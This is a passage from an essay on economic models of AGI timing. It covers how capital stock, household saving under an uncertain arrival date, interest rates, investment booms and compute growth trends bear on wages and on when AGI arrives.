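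Keeping each run's AGI date paired with its capital stock preserves the connection between them, which averaging the two separately would lose. If early dates in the simulation come mostly from low training requirements, the runs with early dates will also tend to be those in which people had little time to build machines.

Some timing models don't produce the data needed to calculate economic outcomes for each possible date. METR's model and the AI Futures Model, for example, have no capital stock for the whole economy. *GATE* does, and users can export its yearly values along with the share of tasks automated and the split of compute between training and running AI. *GATE* doesn't report wages, but a forecaster could calculate them by assuming that workers earn what they add to output.

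Output based on *GATE*'s capital stock should be calculated with *GATE*'s production function. That capital stock excludes AI chips, which *GATE* tracks separately, so using it in Korinek and Suh's formula would undercount capital. A forecaster who brings a capital path into Korinek and Suh's model also has to turn off the households' saving decisions. Otherwise the AGI date and the economic outcomes will be based on different amounts of capital in the same year.

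### Saving for a date nobody knows

Even a complete path can be wrong if it leaves out what people expect. Households in Korinek and Suh's simulations know from the start how automation will proceed, so in the twenty-year scenario they know that AGI is twenty years away and build up capital in advance. Even before year 14, the economy differs slightly from the version in which a government later holds automation back.

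A forecaster who averages the five-year and twenty-year scenarios is combining two worlds in which everyone is certain of the date. Real people are about as unsure as the forecaster, so they have to make one decision about saving that suits several possible dates.

In Maresca's 2025 model, each household believes that transformative AI might arrive in any of the next 60 years, or never. When it arrives, it replaces all human labor at once, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year. Each year the economy's path splits into a branch where AI arrives and one where it doesn't. On the second branch, households move that year's probability to the remaining possibilities and choose again. The probabilities come from forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and from Metaculus forecasts, which put more weight on the near future.

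The main results depend on who gets the income from AI labor. In the baseline, each household receives a share in proportion to its wealth on the day AI arrives, so a household that is 10 percent richer gets 10 percent more. Saving becomes a contest. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that AI arrives next year, and that the future income from a household's share of AI labor would be worth five times its wealth. An extra dollar of capital then brings an expected 0.02 × 5, or 10 cents, on top of its ordinary return. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore the fact that a richer household values an extra dollar less.)

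Bonds don't count toward the share of AI labor, so lenders want a high interest rate to make up for the capital they could have held. In the first year, Maresca finds these rates:

| Beliefs about the date | Who gets AI labor | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Everyone equally | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | In proportion to wealth | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | Everyone equally | 3.07% | 5.66% |
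| Metaculus | In proportion to wealth | 16.34% | 12.47% |

In all four cases, AI hasn't arrived and technology is the same. With the contest, replacing Cotra's probabilities with those from Metaculus raises the one-year rate by 6.5 percentage points. Making the division of AI labor even more favorable to the rich adds at most about two points.

Saving changes even more. With the contest, households at first save around 80 percent of output. Without it, they consume more than total output for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be much richer later, and this runs down the capital stock. So with the same probabilities for the date, AI could arrive in an economy with far more capital than today's or in one with less. Korinek and Suh's bounds on wages don't apply in either case.

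Maresca calls the 80 percent figure extreme and expects borrowing limits, differing beliefs and gradual automation to moderate it. All households in the model start equally rich and save equally, so none ends up richer than the others. They would all be better off if they could agree to save less. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, but even the direction depends on the assumption that wealth will buy a share of AI labor.

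Some of this saving would probably go into AI, which could bring the date of AGI forward, but the 2025 model's probabilities don't change with this investment, as Maresca acknowledges. A model that included the effect would have to find beliefs about the date that match the date they lead to. As an invented example, suppose that when people expect AGI in 20 years, they invest enough to bring it about in 16, and that each year they take off their expectation brings the actual date half a year closer. If they expect AGI in 16 years, it arrives in 14, and if they expect it in 14, it arrives in 13. The expected and actual dates agree at 12 years.

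Mistaken beliefs can change the economy. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, investors overestimate the return on AI-related capital for a while. High share prices lead companies to build more, and automation shifts income toward owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income as they get richer. If enough capital exists by the time investors notice their mistake, these savings sustain it permanently. Share prices fall back, but wages stay higher than they would have been without the boom, even though workers receive a smaller share of income. If investors notice before enough capital has been built, the economy returns to its original path.

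Caballero's model limits how much AI labor companies can deploy, so it doesn't include AGI or the wage collapse that might follow. It is still relevant to the table of capital stocks above. Two economies with identical technology can end up with different amounts of capital depending on how long a boom lasts, and a date from a timing model contains no information about the boom's length.

A forecaster who takes high share prices as evidence that AGI is near could be wrong, because investors may be buying the shares partly as insurance against AGI. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) assumes that an AI breakthrough that takes income away from ordinary households has the same probability every year. Households buy shares in AI companies partly because those shares pay more in the years when households lose income. This demand raises share prices before any breakthrough happens. The insurance is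 incomplete because households can't buy shares in private AI companies.

### Turning a conditional model into a timing model

An economist could extend one model instead of joining two. Korinek and Suh list endogenous innovation among the next steps for their work. To derive the date, their model would also need a rule for spending on AI, a price of compute, a research law, and a measured limit to the complexity of human tasks.

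Korinek and Suh justify their steadily rising automation index with two trends. Chip performance doubles about every two years, and the compute used for leading AI systems has doubled about every six months. Suppose measurements showed that the hardest human task takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the hardest one machines can do now, a gap of ten doublings. AGI would then arrive in twenty years on the chip trend and in five years on the compute trend, the same two timelines that Korinek and Suh assume.

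The second trend is faster mainly because developers have kept spending more, so the date depends heavily on how spending is assumed to grow. If people always spent the same share of output on AI and the economy grew by 2 percent a year, AGI would take about nineteen years. If the rapid growth in spending lasted two more years and then stopped, AGI would take fourteen years. AI spending comes out of the same output that households consume or invest in other machines, so the extended model would determine capital and the date together. The same date could then no longer have two possible wages, at least for a given set of inputs.

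A research law would let spending improve chips and algorithms instead of only buying more hardware. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a simple one:

pace of progress = productivity of research × (compute used for research)^½

In the paper's model, quadrupling the compute used for research doubles the pace of research. Total compute doubles every six months, so if research gets a constant share of it, the pace doubles every year even before AI makes research more productive. Progress that would take ten years at today's pace then takes about three. The model also has research going ten times as fast at the level of Top-Expert-Dominating AI as at the Automated Coder, for the same compute. Nobody can have measured this tenfold difference directly, because neither kind of AI exists yet.

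The four additions have very uneven evidence behind them:

| Addition | What economists have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Price of compute | Decades of data on chip performance per dollar | Knowledge of when physical limits will slow the trend |
| Spending rule | Good records of what companies have spent | Evidence of how spending responds to AI that can do most work |
| Research law | Estimates for software and hardware | Agreement on how strongly research effort pays off |
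| Complexity limit | Rough comparisons with the human brain | Any direct measurement |

The data are best for the price of compute, though even a long trend can slow sharply, as it did for ordinary processors. Past spending is well documented, but that doesn't establish a rule for future spending, and neither Davidson's wartime analogies nor the planner in *GATE* is a reliable guide to what real investors will do. Estimates of the returns to software research are consistent with progress either fading or accelerating.

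The complexity limit is the weakest part, and it isn't clear what to measure. If the limit were the computation of a human brain, machines would already have passed it, since by Restrepo's figures the world's computers are at least a thousand times as powerful as one brain. AI still can't do everything, so something else must be the obstacle, most likely what it takes to train a system that can. Timing models therefore use a training requirement, but Sarma and colleagues note that its link to AGI is also an assumption.

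The training requirements that users can enter in *GATE* span eight powers of ten. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it will reach the two ends of that range eight years apart. If growth slowed to the pace of the chip trend alone, the gap would be more than fifty years. Better data on prices and spending would show which of these growth rates to expect, but wouldn't narrow the range of training requirements.
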